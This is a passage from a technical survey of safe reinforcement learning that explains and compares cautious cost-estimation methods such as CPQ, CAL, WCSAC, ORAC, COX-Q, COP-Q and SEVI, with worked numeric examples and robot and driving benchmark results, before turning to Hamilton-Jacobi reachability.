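with K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)². |A| is the number of actions, and λ₀ to λ_{T−1} are the values of the multiplier during training. Ordinary policy learning has only the first two terms, which shrink as T grows. The safety limit adds the third. A lower χ makes K larger, so a stricter limit allows slower convergence.

At the paper's settings, K is about 5,600, and tightening χ from 0.05 to 0 adds only 0.05 to it. Any slowdown that matters would have to come through λ, which stays higher when the limit is harder to meet. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' argument that the sum of the λ values stays bounded relies on λ always decreasing during training, but λ has to rise whenever failures exceed the limit. If λ settles at a positive value, the sum grows in proportion to T and the third term never disappears.

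The total number of failures during training is also bounded. If the limit tightens in proportion to 1/√t, total failures after T steps grow no faster than √T, so quadrupling the training at most doubles the bound. This bound also depends on the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions, and like the earlier failure bound, it holds only if Δ is large enough.

### Five simulated robot tasks

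The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested each method on five tasks, with four random seeds and episodes of 500 steps. In two tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to cross a maze with traps, and failed if it spent 25 steps inside them. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block across a table, without toppling it in one task and without letting it leave a marked area in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk fast without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand.

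They compared Conservative Safety Critics with four alternatives:

- an ordinary algorithm with no safety measures
- the same algorithm with 10 subtracted from the reward for each failure
- CPO, the constrained method that limits each policy step
- a safety critic made of 20 networks, which judges uncertainty from their disagreement

The new method reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the group of 20 networks also eventually brought failures close to zero, but they took longer and had more failures along the way. The paper gives the limit for this comparison as 0.03 in the main text and 0.05 in the appendix.

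Across the limits tested, a stricter χ led to fewer failures, but reward grew more slowly, on every task. Failures still occurred at χ = 0, mainly because the critic's errors are large early in training. Average failures fell to the specified level after about 500 episodes.

In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues put 1,000 steps into the buffer before training, each labeled unsafe if the car was inside a trap and safe otherwise. All methods failed less often with this data than without it, and theirs benefited most.

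It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the conservative penalty. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance each time, although the table formula implies that the overestimate should change a hundredfold over that range. Perhaps the cap on Q_C removes the difference, or the order of the estimates matters more than their size. Most of the benefit may also come from choosing the safest of a hundred candidates, which the agent would do at any α. A run with α = 0 and everything else unchanged would have distinguished between these explanations.

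### Fixed datasets that mix safe and unsafe behavior

Offline, any protection against underestimated cost has to come from the training objective, since the agent cannot test the critic's guesses.

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out a possible conflict in the obvious approach of training a cost critic, applying the cost limit and keeping the policy close to the data. If half the data come from an unsafe policy, a policy that resembles the data will be unsafe too. Discarding the unsafe half resolves the conflict but also removes the highest-reward steps, many of which a safe policy could have used.

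Their method, CPQ, requires no resemblance. It treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe, in three steps.

It begins by deciding which actions are unfamiliar. A *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it, learns to encode the recorded actions in each state. Codes for typical actions stay close to a standard normal distribution. If the code for one of the policy's actions strays from it by more than a set amount, CPQ flags the action. The cost critic then minimizes

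E_data[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²] − α E_flagged[Q_C(s, a)]

which raises the predicted cost of flagged actions only. CPQ keeps increasing α until their predicted cost passes 1.5 times the limit. Conservative Safety Critics raises the estimates of whatever the current policy does; Xu and colleagues avoided this because it would also penalize a policy for taking familiar actions.

Next, CPQ changes the reward critic. When it computes the value of the next step, it uses the full predicted reward if the predicted cost is within the limit and zero otherwise. Zero is the most pessimistic value because rewards in this setting are never negative. Finally, the policy maximizes the same filtered reward. CPQ does not use a Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues tried one, but it worked poorly because the inflated costs of flagged actions also distorted the estimates for familiar actions near them.

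They prove that a large enough α raises the predicted cost of every flagged action above the limit, provided that the action appears in the data. The proof doesn't cover actions that never appear there. They also prove that the final policy's *predicted* cost is within the limit. Its true cost could still be higher, because the critic's estimates for familiar actions come only from the usual Bellman fit, with no deliberate bias toward caution.

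Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots that had to move while limiting the torque on their joints. Each dataset had two million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ kept to the limit and earned more reward than two offline methods that combined a Lagrange multiplier with a requirement to stay near the data. It sometimes stayed well below the limit because the autoencoder had wrongly flagged familiar actions as unfamiliar, which made the policy more cautious than necessary.

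An independent evaluation was much less favorable to CPQ. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) assembled datasets for 38 tasks and tested seven methods with three cost limits and three seeds each. The table gives some of their results for CPQ and for plain imitation of the safe trajectories. Costs are shown as multiples of the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

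| Task | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | Imitation reward | Imitation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons, easier version | 0.42 | 9.66 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Car pressing buttons, harder version | 0.37 | 12.51 | −0.01 | 0.63 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Average over driving tasks | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

CPQ's policies were unsafe in the button tasks and barely moved in the driving tasks. Their average cost across the benchmark's Safety Gymnasium tasks, which include the button tasks and the walker, was 3.15 times the limit, the highest of the seven methods. Liu and colleagues found similar swings in the other methods based on learned values. They attribute the swings to small errors, which can remove the penalty almost entirely or make the policy far too cautious when a method enforces a cost limit. Such errors affect CPQ especially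 strongly because it counts an action's reward either in full or not at all.

CPQ is also sensitive to mislabeled data. When Liu and colleagues relabeled some dangerous trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's reward fell and its safety cost rose sharply in the Safety Gymnasium tasks.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to imitate whole sequences of behavior, with an added penalty based on learned reward and cost values. The model consistently outperformed strong earlier methods across the 38 tasks of the same benchmark, and it adapted to new cost limits without retraining.

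### Datasets with almost no failures

All of these methods need recorded failures. Where failure is expensive, the records may contain none, because an operator stops the robot whenever a collision is near. The last state before the operator steps in then counts as safe, although the robot would have crashed without help. In that state, the robot is like the car that is still 30 meters from the wall but can no longer stop.

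Raising the predicted cost of untried actions does little here, because the dangerous actions are already in the data. Every recorded cost is zero, so a critic that fits the data predicts zero cost for all the recorded actions, including those that led up to the operator's intervention.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with imagined failures. Their method, PROCO, gives a large language model a written description of the safety rule and instructs it to write a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, applying a stricter standard than the rule itself. The program must flag all of 100 real unsafe examples and should flag only a moderate share of the safe data. If it fails either check, the language model receives the results and rewrites the program.

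PROCO also trains several models of the robot's dynamics on the safe data. It simulates short sequences of actions from recorded states, adds random noise to the actions for variety, and keeps only the sequences that break the rule. These supply the failures that the dataset lacks. A critic of the margin type then learns from real and simulated steps. For the simulated steps, its training uses the most dangerous next state that any of the dynamics models predicts.

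The strict labels compensate for errors in these models. These errors accumulate with every simulated step, so a failure ten steps away is harder to predict than one three steps away. Labeling states near a violation as unsafe leaves fewer steps between a doomed state and the first state labeled unsafe. Xue and colleagues prove a bound in which the predicted danger of a doomed state falls as the number of steps and the model error grow.

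Researchers tested PROCO by adding it to three existing offline methods on 17 navigation and speed-limit tasks. They removed every unsafe step from the datasets except for the 100 examples per task. A cost of 1 means ten violations per episode, and any result at or below that counts as safe.

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average cost, alone | Average cost, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
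|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

CCAC, a method that relies on conservative cost estimates, was safe on only 3 of the 17 tasks, and its average cost of 12.55 was the highest in the comparison. On those three tasks its reward was zero or negative, where zero is the lowest reward in the dataset. This supports the point about familiar actions, that a cautious critic needs some evidence of failure.

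When Xue and colleagues added PROCO to FISOR, FISOR's average reward fell by almost three quarters, and its reward was zero or slightly negative on both tasks in which a car presses buttons. An agent that does so little has few opportunities to fail, so part of the gain in safety probably comes from inactivity.

PROCO's critic was accurate, however. Xue and colleagues compared its classifications of states with those of a FISOR critic trained on plentiful unsafe data. PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR critic classified it as unsafe. Most disagreements were over states that only PROCO's critic classified as unsafe.

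In ablation tests, safety dropped when PROCO relabeled the recorded data but simulated nothing, and also when the language model wrote a program that merely matched the rule. Training the policy and the reward critic on the imagined steps as well kept safety high but lowered reward, because errors in the dynamics models distorted the reward estimates. Longer simulations reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are hard to learn, and made little difference in the speed-limit tasks. Of the language models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 led to less safe policies.

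Xue and colleagues then put the unsafe data back in stages. With 10%, 20% or 50% of it restored, FISOR with PROCO was still much safer than FISOR alone. With all of it restored, adding PROCO still reduced the safety cost, but FISOR alone earned more reward.

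## Bounds from groups of critics and from cost distributions

A penalty on untried actions depends on how often each action appears in the data. Another way to make a cost estimate cautious is to measure its uncertainty and raise the estimate in proportion. Training several critics measures the uncertainty that comes from having too few examples, while learning the whole distribution of costs measures the uncertainty that comes from chance, when the same action sometimes ends well and sometimes badly.

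### Mean plus k standard deviations

CAL, the algorithm by Wu and colleagues, trains several cost critics on the same data. The critics have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, they should arrive at similar predictions. Elsewhere the predictions depend more on the starting weights, so the critics disagree. CAL then uses

estimated cost = mean + k × standard deviation

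both to update the policy and to update the multiplier λ. Suppose three critics judge three actions and the cost limit is 25.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of the three critics | 18, 20, 22 | 10, 20, 30 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Estimated cost, k = 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| k = 0.5 | 20.8 | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| k = 1 | 21.6 | 28.2 | 12.8 |
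| k = 4 | 26.5 | 52.7 | 15.3 |
| True cost | 20 | 28 | 40 |

Actions A and B have the same mean estimate, so an agent with k = 0 treats them the same. With k between about 0.6 and 3.1, the agent correctly accepts A and rejects B. With a larger k, it also rejects A, even though A is safe. It accepts action C at every k up to 16 because the critics' estimates for C are close together and far too low.

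Many algorithms take the larger of two critics' cost estimates instead. This is the same rule with k = 1, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them. Small groups also tend to understate the spread. For independent, normally distributed estimates, the formula CAL uses gives on average only 72% of the true standard deviation with three estimates and 87% with six.

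Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 on all but one task, with four critics for locomotion and six for navigation. A larger k generally lowered cost, but too large a value limited reward. Adding critics also tended to lower cost. This effect was clearest on CarButton2, a difficult task in which a car-like robot must press the right button among moving obstacles, and was small on two easier tasks.

CAL has a second component that is meant to win back some of the lost reward. It replaces λ in the policy update with

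max{0, λ − c(d − estimated cost)}

where d is the cost limit and c is usually 10. If λ is 3 and the estimate is 0.2 above the limit, the weight on cost rises to 5. If the estimate is 0.2 below the limit, the weight falls to 1. The policy therefore oscillates less around the limit and collects more data in one region. The critics' disagreement there shrinks, and the safety margin shrinks with it. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, the disagreement fell toward zero during training and the raised estimate approached the true cost.

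They also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL missed the advertisers' target return 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them. Its violation rate was still far higher than an upper bound on cost is supposed to allow.

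### When critics agree on a wrong answer

Action C in the table shows the main weakness of the approach. Each critic's estimate is the true cost plus an error b that all the critics share and an error particular to that critic. The standard deviation measures only the particular errors. With many critics, the group's estimate is at least the true cost only if k times the standard deviation is at least as large as the shared underestimate. Adding critics gives a better measure of the spread but no information about b.

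The most obvious reason critics make the same errors is that they learn from the same data. When an action fails only rarely, the records may contain no failures at all. Every critic then learns that the action's cost is zero, so the standard deviation across critics is also zero, and adding any multiple of it leaves the estimate unchanged. Critics with the same architecture may also extrapolate in similar ways. Policy training then favors actions with a low combined estimate, including those whose cost the critics all underestimate. Shared errors would explain why Wu and colleagues' bound was too low early in training on a task with sparse costs.

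Giving each critic a different sample of the data does not help if none of the data include the failure. A more promising remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each critic, so that their predictions differ until data make them agree. Li and colleagues suggest this for their own method, COX-Q, whose critics learn from pooled predictions and may become too similar on unfamiliar inputs.

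### The average of the worst outcomes

Even with exact estimates, a limit on average cost allows rare disasters, as in the earlier example of a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For that policy, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, so a limit of 25 on CVaR rules it out. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and a smaller α makes the constraint stricter.

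Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, put this measure into a Lagrangian algorithm. Their critic modeled the future cost of an action as a normal distribution, for which

CVaR = mean + m × standard deviation

with m equal to 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. The formula looks just like CAL's, but its standard deviation describes how much the outcomes vary, while CAL's describes how much the critics disagree.

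A normal distribution is a poor model of rare, large costs. The policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten has a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives a CVaR of 63 where the true value is 100. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that can learn the distribution without assuming its shape. The critic predicts a set of quantiles, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. To learn that quantile, training penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles at the cost that one outcome in ten exceeds. Averaging the highest quantiles then gives CVaR.

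Guarding against random variation in cost does not guard against estimates that are wrong for lack of data. Suppose an action has been tried thousands of times and has a cost of 0 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. Well-trained critics will all estimate a mean of 10, so CAL accepts the action at any reasonable k, while a constraint on CVaR rejects it. More data would not change either result. Suppose instead that an action always has a cost of 40, but the agent has never tried it. A single distributional critic may predict a narrow range around 12, and the CVaR of that range will also be close to 12.

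The tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to learn, because at α = 0.05 only about ten of every 200 outcomes fall in it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) objects that WCSAC sets λ from its critic's estimate of the tail, so the penalty stays too weak if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. The paper proposes setting λ from the costs of actual episodes instead.

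### Cautious learning with optimistic exploration

Tail constraints can also stop an agent from finding the safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, which is within the limit, but its worst 5% of outcomes cost 20. The long route is therefore the right choice at α = 0.05.

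An agent that constrained mean cost took the short route in all ten runs. WCSAC found the long route in six of ten runs, and in three of ten when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the other runs it took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost and never correcting the estimate, because it avoided that route.

Their algorithm, ORAC, uses one policy for the task and a slightly different one for collecting data. The task policy learns with WCSAC's cautious cost estimate. The data-collection policy shifts each action toward what would be better under optimistic estimates of reward and cost. These estimates use the mean and standard deviation across a group of critics, adding several standard deviations to the mean for reward and subtracting one or two for cost. ORAC applies the subtraction to each cost quantile separately, so the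 cost estimate is optimistic where the critics disagree but still includes the worst outcomes. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one.

On standard navigation tasks, most of the benefit came from the tail constraint itself. The table shows results averaged over ten seeds, with a limit of 10 on the worst half of episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | Mean cost | Worst half | PointButton1 reward | Mean cost | Worst half |
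|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag (mean cost only) | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

WCSAC cut mean cost by about two-thirds and reduced reward by less than 4%. The rewards of WCSAC and ORAC differed by less than the variation between seeds. In a simulation of a building's energy system with random power cuts, caution reduced reward far more, from −606 for SAC-Lag to −1,417 for WCSAC and −1,299 for ORAC.

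Tetteh and Fleming got much worse results with a stricter test, which required the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to stay within 25. They tried 17 settings on PointGoal1, including a critic with 32 cost quantiles, and none met the requirement. As the penalty grew, reward fell toward zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. The two results do not contradict each other, because Tetteh and Fleming used longer episodes than McCarthy and colleagues (1,000 steps against 400), trained their agents for a fifth as many steps, and measured the worst tenth of episodes rather than the worst half.

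In locomotion, a controller that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC met the same requirement on every seed for three of four robots. But on the two robots where they tested it, a variant that averaged all the cost quantiles also met the requirement, so the tail estimate was not essential. They suggest that success depends on how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and rewarding. In their sample, every HalfCheetah episode was safe and earned a high reward, whereas only 7% of PointButton1 episodes were safe.

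### COX-Q: removing the lowest costs and limiting exploration

Unlike ORAC, COX-Q is designed to keep costs within the limit while it collects data, and it also uses a different cautious estimate. For the speed-limit tasks, it trains five cost critics with 25 quantiles each, pools all 125 values and discards the lowest five. The critics then learn from the remaining 120.

In a smaller example, two critics predict four quantiles each: 0, 2, 6 and 20 from one, and 0, 4, 8 and 24 from the other. The average of all eight is 8, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 10.7. CVaR at α = 0.25 would keep only the highest two and give 22. Truncation is therefore a mild form of CVaR, and discarding five values out of 125 is the same as setting α to 0.96. For a normal distribution this raises the estimate by only 0.09 standard deviations, but the increase accumulates because the Bellman update applies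 it again at every step. The pool mixes the critics' disagreement with the variation in outcomes, so truncation responds to both without separating them.

Li and colleagues truncated the cost distribution only in the speed-limit tasks. In navigation, where costs and goal rewards are both sparse, they found that removing values could suppress learning. COX-Q kept the pooled quantiles in the navigation tasks and constrained the upper half of the cost distribution, much as WCSAC does.

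For exploration, COX-Q shifts the policy's action in two stages. It chooses a direction and then a step length.

If the predicted cost is within the limit, the direction is the one that raises the optimistic reward estimate fastest. If the predicted cost is above the limit, the direction has to improve reward without increasing cost. Suppose a car's action consists of throttle and steering. One more unit of throttle raises predicted reward by 3 and predicted cost by 1, while one more unit of steering raises reward by 1 and leaves cost unchanged. At λ = 1, reward minus λ times cost rises by 2 per unit of throttle and 1 per unit of steering. Following that slope would mean more throttle and a higher cost, in a state that is already too dangerous. COX-Q removes the part of the direction that raises cost, which leaves only the steering. (This assumes that the policy varies both controls equally.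 Otherwise, the calculation gives more weight to the control that varies more.)

The step length then depends on how much of the cost limit remains:

step = min(largest allowed step, (d − predicted mean cost)/cost increase per unit of step)

With a limit of 1 and a predicted cost of 0.7 that rises by 0.6 per unit of step, the step is 0.5. If the direction lowers cost, COX-Q takes the full step. If it raises cost and the predicted cost already exceeds the limit, the step is zero. A limit of 1 is realistic because Li and colleagues convert the episode limit to the critics' discounted scale. In their navigation tasks, a limit of 10 per 400-step episode becomes about 1 on the critic's output.

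A slower control adjusts the largest allowed step, shrinking it when recent data-collection costs exceed the limit. The published formula for this adjustment has the sign reversed, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear. This second control matters because the step length depends on the *average* predicted cost, with no margin for error, which allows steps that are too large if the critics underestimate cost.

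Li and colleagues ran ten seeds per method on four speed-limit tasks and five navigation tasks. In the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q had nearly zero cost in tests and kept data-collection costs under the limit, stated as 5 in the main text but 25 in the appendix. Every other off-policy method had higher data-collection costs on at least one task. In navigation, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the alternatives, with the clearest gains on the harder tasks, and its costs settled below 10.

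The new exploration rule contributed little to the navigation results. Versions with ORAC's exploration or with none performed about as well, because the directions for reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early steps.

The third test used simulated driving in traffic. Each unsafe event, such as a collision or leaving the road, had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01, or one event per thousand episodes. Li and colleagues trained each method once and tested it in 2,000 episodes per scenario. For this comparison, they gave ORAC the same type of critics as COX-Q.

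| Scenario | Measure | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collisions in tests | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Collisions in tests | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
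| T-junction | Collisions in tests | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, and it did not wait behind the slow car until time ran out, as ORAC often did. CAL, which does not explore optimistically, had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios but more collisions afterward. These results come from a single seed, so a difference such as 12 versus 18 collisions could easily be due to chance. All the methods stayed well above the cost limit. COX-Q's average cost was about 0.07 at the intersection and 0.5 when overtaking, which is about seven and fifty times the limit.

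### COP-Q: full caution for cost, less for reward

Most of these algorithms also use a low estimate of reward to avoid overestimating it. Li and colleagues argue in the COP-Q paper that two separate cautious estimates are too pessimistic together. In the earlier example, one critic predicts a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and the other predicts a reward of 5 and no cost. Separate bounds combine the lower reward of 5 with the higher cost of 4. At λ = 1 this gives a score of 1, although the critics' own scores are 6 and 5.

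The problem arises when critics that predict more reward also predict more cost. COP-Q measures this with the correlation ρ between the critics' cost and reward estimates. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, with subscripts c for cost and r for reward, and let β set the overall level of caution. COP-Q then uses

cost estimate = μ_c + βσ_c × λ/√(1 + λ²)

reward estimate = μ_r − βσ_r × (√(1 − ρ²) − λρ)/√(1 + λ²)

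These formulas come from a *Cholesky factorization*, which writes the covariance matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. The triangular matrix depends on whether cost or reward comes first. COP-Q puts cost first, so the cost estimate depends only on the uncertainty about cost, and the whole correction for correlation is applied to the reward estimate. If reward came first, a correlation could make the cost estimate less cautious.

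Suppose the mean reward is 8 with a standard deviation of 3, the mean cost is 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and λ and β are both 1.

| Correlation ρ | Cost estimate | Reward estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The cost estimate is the same in every row. At ρ = 0.6 the reduction in the reward estimate almost disappears, and at 0.8 the estimate is higher than the critics' average. COP-Q's reward estimate can therefore become optimistic, and with a larger λ this happens at a weaker correlation. The margin added to the cost estimate also depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the cost estimate is only a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean, so the protection is weak while the multiplier is small.

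Li and colleagues first tested COP-Q on four simulated robots whose episodes ended when they fell. In these tasks the safety value was a reward for staying upright and moving forward. The table shows the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten seeds.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower value for each objective, shared critics | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
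| Separate critics for each objective | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Critic with the lower combined score | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

On the humanoid, the other methods fell in more than 90% of episodes. Their reward curves were also much lower, so they had probably not learned to walk in the available training time. A less pessimistic estimate made the robot safer here because staying upright was a skill it had to learn. On the hopper, the method that was cautious only about the total fell 253 times, which supports the earlier warning about combined scores.

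Li and colleagues compared COP-Q with CAL and SACLag-UCB, a Lagrangian method with two cautious cost critics, on tasks with a cost limit. In the four navigation tasks, with six seeds and a limit of 10, CAL and SACLag-UCB ended with nearly zero cost and much lower reward than COP-Q, which used more of the permitted cost but stayed within the limit. COP-Q's reward was comparable to ORAC's on three of the four tasks. Li and colleagues published these results as training curves, without a table of final values. In the speed-limit tasks, CAL and SACLag-UCB met the limit but learned more slowly than COP-Q, while SAC-Lag, which has a single cost critic, exceeded the limit on three of four robots.

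For both comparisons, Li and colleagues ran CAL with one critic update per environment step instead of the original 20, so it was not at its most cautious. They had found while testing COX-Q that 20 updates per step quickly make CAL too conservative when costs are either 0 or 1.

It is less certain that the correlation explains COP-Q's advantage. In navigation, the average correlation between reward and safety ranged from −0.09 to −0.25, where a negative value means that more reward goes with less safety. At λ = 1, correlations of this size shrink the reduction in reward by only 9% to 28%, though the effect grows with λ. COP-Q also used a β of 0.5 in navigation, so its cost estimates were never more than half a standard deviation above the mean, whereas taking the higher of two critics adds a full standard deviation. Some of the extra reward may come from being less cautious about cost.

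The factorization becomes unstable when the critics' cost and reward estimates lie almost on a straight line, because the term √(1 − ρ²) is then sensitive to small errors in the correlation ρ. Raising ρ from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the term by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.14, while raising it from 0 to 0.04 changes the term by less than 0.1%. COP-Q estimates ρ from as few as three critics. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, 29% of the time.

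A similar instability occurs when the critics disagree far less about cost than about reward. Li and colleagues created this condition by replacing the safety signal with a simple label for whether the robot was still upright. COP-Q lost its safety advantage over separate critics, and training became erratic on the hopper and the humanoid. This limits the method in practice because designers often have only such a label as a safety signal.

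### SEVI: uncertainty from one network on a real robot

A group of critics takes longer to evaluate than a single one, which matters when a robot must check each action before executing it. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a network to report its own uncertainty along with the predicted risk. Its four outputs are m, which gives the predicted probability of failure, and ν, α and β, which describe the evidence behind that prediction. (These α and β are unrelated to the ones above.) The epistemic uncertainty is

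β/(ν(α − 1))

where ν acts roughly like a count of supporting observations. With α = 2 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 at ν = 2 and 0.1 at ν = 10.

SEVI sets separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty instead of adding a margin to the predicted risk. If either threshold is exceeded, a recovery policy takes over. SEVI trains two networks that each estimate both quantities, and it uses the higher risk and the higher uncertainty. On the real robot, the uncertainty threshold was 0.45, so an action with a predicted risk of only 20% would trigger recovery at an uncertainty of 0.5. The recovery policy learned from human demonstrations that started near failure.

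In the hardware experiment, a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of the circuit board. Shithil and Liu ran three sessions of three hours for each method and tested each final policy 50 times.

| Method | Success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy (SERL) | 71% | 56 |
| Recovery when an ordinary critic predicts high risk | 68% | 35 |
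| SEVI, risk threshold only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty thresholds | 83% | 15 |

All the methods with recovery used the same recovery policy, so the halving of unsafe events between the last two rows comes from the uncertainty threshold. In two simulated tasks with five seeds each, adding this threshold reduced unsafe events from 234 to 154 in one and from 360 to 310 in the other.

Shithil and Liu compared the predictions of SEVI's critic with those of a group of five critics. On the robot, SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the group took 8.2. When they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe attempts) was 74%, compared with 64% for the group, but SEVI still missed 43% of the unsafe attempts. They did not use the group to trigger recovery during training, so it is unknown whether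 the group would have prevented as many unsafe events as SEVI did.

The four outputs may also not cleanly separate ignorance from chance. The part of the training objective that fits the data depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, the pairs ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 4, β = 1.6 fit the data equally well but give uncertainties of 1 and 0.4, which fall on opposite sides of the robot's threshold. Only an extra penalty on confident errors favors one pair over another. However, when Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 and then 200 recordings of the same kind of failure, its uncertainty about new examples fell each time, as an estimate of ignorance should.

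## Cautious estimates of the worst future safety margin

A margin value depends on the worst moment ahead, so an estimate that misses that moment is wrong even if it predicts everything else well. A learned margin can be too high for the same reasons that a learned cost can be too low. Failures are rare, and the policy tends to choose actions whose risk is underestimated. The usual learning rule for margins also adds an optimistic error, which would remain even with unlimited data.

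### Computing the edge of the safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, defines the margin value and computes it for small enough systems. It works backward from the end of a time horizon. With no time left, a state's value is its current distance from failure, l(s). With slightly more time left, the value is the smaller of l(s) and the best value the system can reach in that interval. Each repetition lengthens the horizon, and the set of states with a negative value grows.

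The braking car from the earlier example is 30 meters from a wall and moving at 20 meters per second. Over a horizon of one second, its margin value is 12.5 meters, its distance from the wall when the second ends. Over two seconds the value is zero, and over any longer horizon it is negative. With the same brakes, a car at speed v needs v²/10 meters to stop, so for long horizons V = 0 along the curve where distance equals v²/10, which is the edge of the safe set.

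*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for other tasks, such as reaching a goal by a deadline. The procedure is to choose a score for trajectories and compute its value under the best control and the worst disturbance. The sign of the value shows whether the task is achievable, and the value also gives a controller.

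In continuous time the backward step becomes a differential equation. With τ for the time remaining,

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − l } = 0, and V = l at τ = 0

H is the fastest rate at which any action can raise V. Both terms must be zero or less, and at least one must be exactly zero. Either V equals the present margin, because the present is the worst moment, or V changes with the horizon at rate H.

With 81 points along each axis, the traditional grid needs about 530,000 points for three state variables and about 6 × 10²⁴ for 13. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs V. Training reduces the amount by which the network violates the equation at randomly sampled states and times, so it needs no solved examples. Training begins near τ = 0, where V is known, and gradually lengthens the horizon. The equation contains the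 slopes of V, which common networks represent poorly, so Bansal and Tomlin built their network from sine functions. They applied it to a nine-variable problem with several vehicles and a ten-variable problem with a narrow passage.

### How discounting hides a distant failure

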